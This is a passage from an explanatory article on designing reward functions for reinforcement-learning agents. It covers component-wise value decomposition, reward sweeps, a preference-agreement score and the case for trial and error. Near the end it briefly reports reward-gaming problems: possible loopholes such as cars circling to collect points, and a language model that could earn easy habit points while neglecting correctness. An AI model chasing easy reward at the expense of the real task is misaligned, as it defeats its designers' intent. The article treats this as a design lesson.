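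Sony researchers extended this test to actions that vary continuously, such as the thrust of an engine. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measure how much the direction in which training pushes the action changes when they leave out one component. Because the total is a weighted sum, the measure simplifies to

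$$I_i = \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_a Q - \nabla_a Q_{\text{without } i}\big\| = \lambda\,|w_i|\,\big\|\nabla_a Q_i\big\|$$

where λ is a step size and ∇ₐQᵢ is the slope of component i's value as the action changes. This is the effective weight again, with a slope in place of a gap. Dividing each influence by the total gives shares that a designer can plot over a whole training run.

Such plots helped explain why robots tended to stand still early in training on a hard walking task with obstacles. The penalty for falling had most of the influence at that stage, and the reward for moving forward had little. When MacGlashan and colleagues gradually raised the weight of the falling penalty from 0.01 to 1, the robots made significantly more progress early on. Knox and colleagues had proposed the same schedule for collisions.

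Splitting the value also exposes errors that don't show in the total. A penalty can never have a positive value, but both research groups found networks that predicted a positive value for one. The extra heads made learning harder. A simple version of the Sony method did worse than the ordinary algorithm, while a version that also handled conflicting gradients did slightly better across eight tasks.

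The main limit is that the values describe the current policy. A designer can recompute the sum with a new weight, but can't use the values to predict what the agent will do after training with that weight. The method also requires action values, so it doesn't suit agents that learn a policy mainly from observed returns.

### Sweeping one number

Retraining an agent at several reward scales shows which drive dominates, but requires repeated training runs. Humphrys's search over reward sizes did this for eight modules at once. In a sweep, the experimenter changes one reward number at a time and looks for the point where behavior switches.

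The expert who gave 0.5 for being only hungry set the other rewards to −0.05 for hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. By the same averages as in the table above, fetching food earns more than staying at the water as long as the reward for being only hungry is below about 0.66 when food and water are three steps apart, and below about 0.32 when they are nine steps apart. The expert's 0.5 is between these thresholds, so the function passed in the three-step layout and failed in the nine-step one. A sweep in the three-step layout alone would have made 0.5 look safe.

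### Checking the numbers against people's preferences

Recent tools try to judge reward numbers before anyone trains an agent. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) asks a person to compare pairs of recorded runs and counts how often the reward function ranks them the same way. If there are no ties, the score is agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs.

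In the driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above a parked car, which most people would not do. The other five comparisons match people's preferences, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive constant doesn't change the score, but changing one drive's scale can. The score also depends on which runs people compare. Without the unreliable car, the same reward function would score a perfect 1, although it still allows one crash in every six trips. The score weights every disagreement equally.

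Muslimani and colleagues tested the score in a version of the hunger-and-thirst world. Eleven practitioners chose the better of two reward functions correctly 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. The preferences came from the task's true score, so they were more reliable than a real customer's would be.

A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), had 11 practitioners tune the eight reward weights in *Lunar Lander*. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the score and 20% of the time otherwise. With five or six people per group, the size of the difference is very uncertain. Tuning was slow in both groups, averaging 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without it. The researchers therefore also trained reward models to maximize a smooth version of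 the score. In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, this produced more distinct driving styles than the standard method of learning from preferences.

The score needs enough data to be useful. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), an AI model supplied the preferences, and the score needed about 100 comparisons before it could predict comfortably better than chance which trained agents the model would prefer.

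The reward-difference method needs a separate value for each reward component, and splitting rewards this way is getting easier. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the code of a single reward function so that it returns each component separately.

### The case for trial and error

Designers still use trial and error because it often works. A designer can see an agent drinking forever and fix the numbers, and half of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study named a specific problem before changing theirs. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, such as cars circling to collect points, and think designers had probably caught them through trial and error. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox's team had used trial and error. The alternatives need something a designer may not have, such as a known level of acceptable risk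 or a hundred reliable comparisons, and no general method produces the right numbers in advance.

Designers also learn what they want from observation. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when it changes the designer's understanding of the task or tunes hints kept separate from the true reward. They object to changing the definition of the task until a particular algorithm does well on it. Booth and colleagues similarly advise writing the reward twice, once to define the task and once to help the agent learn. The designer can then judge every later change against the first version, provided that version is right.

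Language-model training still uses hand-set rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a hand-weighted sum of rewards for correctness and for good working habits, such as avoiding redundant tool calls. The sum was easy to tune and produced better behavior than rewarding correctness alone. But, as with Liu and colleagues' length reward, points for the habits were often easier to earn than those for correctness, so a model could neglect correctness.

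Trial and error works best for frequent mistakes. A designer who watched a simulated car for 100 km would probably see no crash even if it drove as badly as the drunk teenager, and so could not tell it from a much safer driver. For rare and serious events, the designer has to calculate the exchange rate because too few of them occur to observe.
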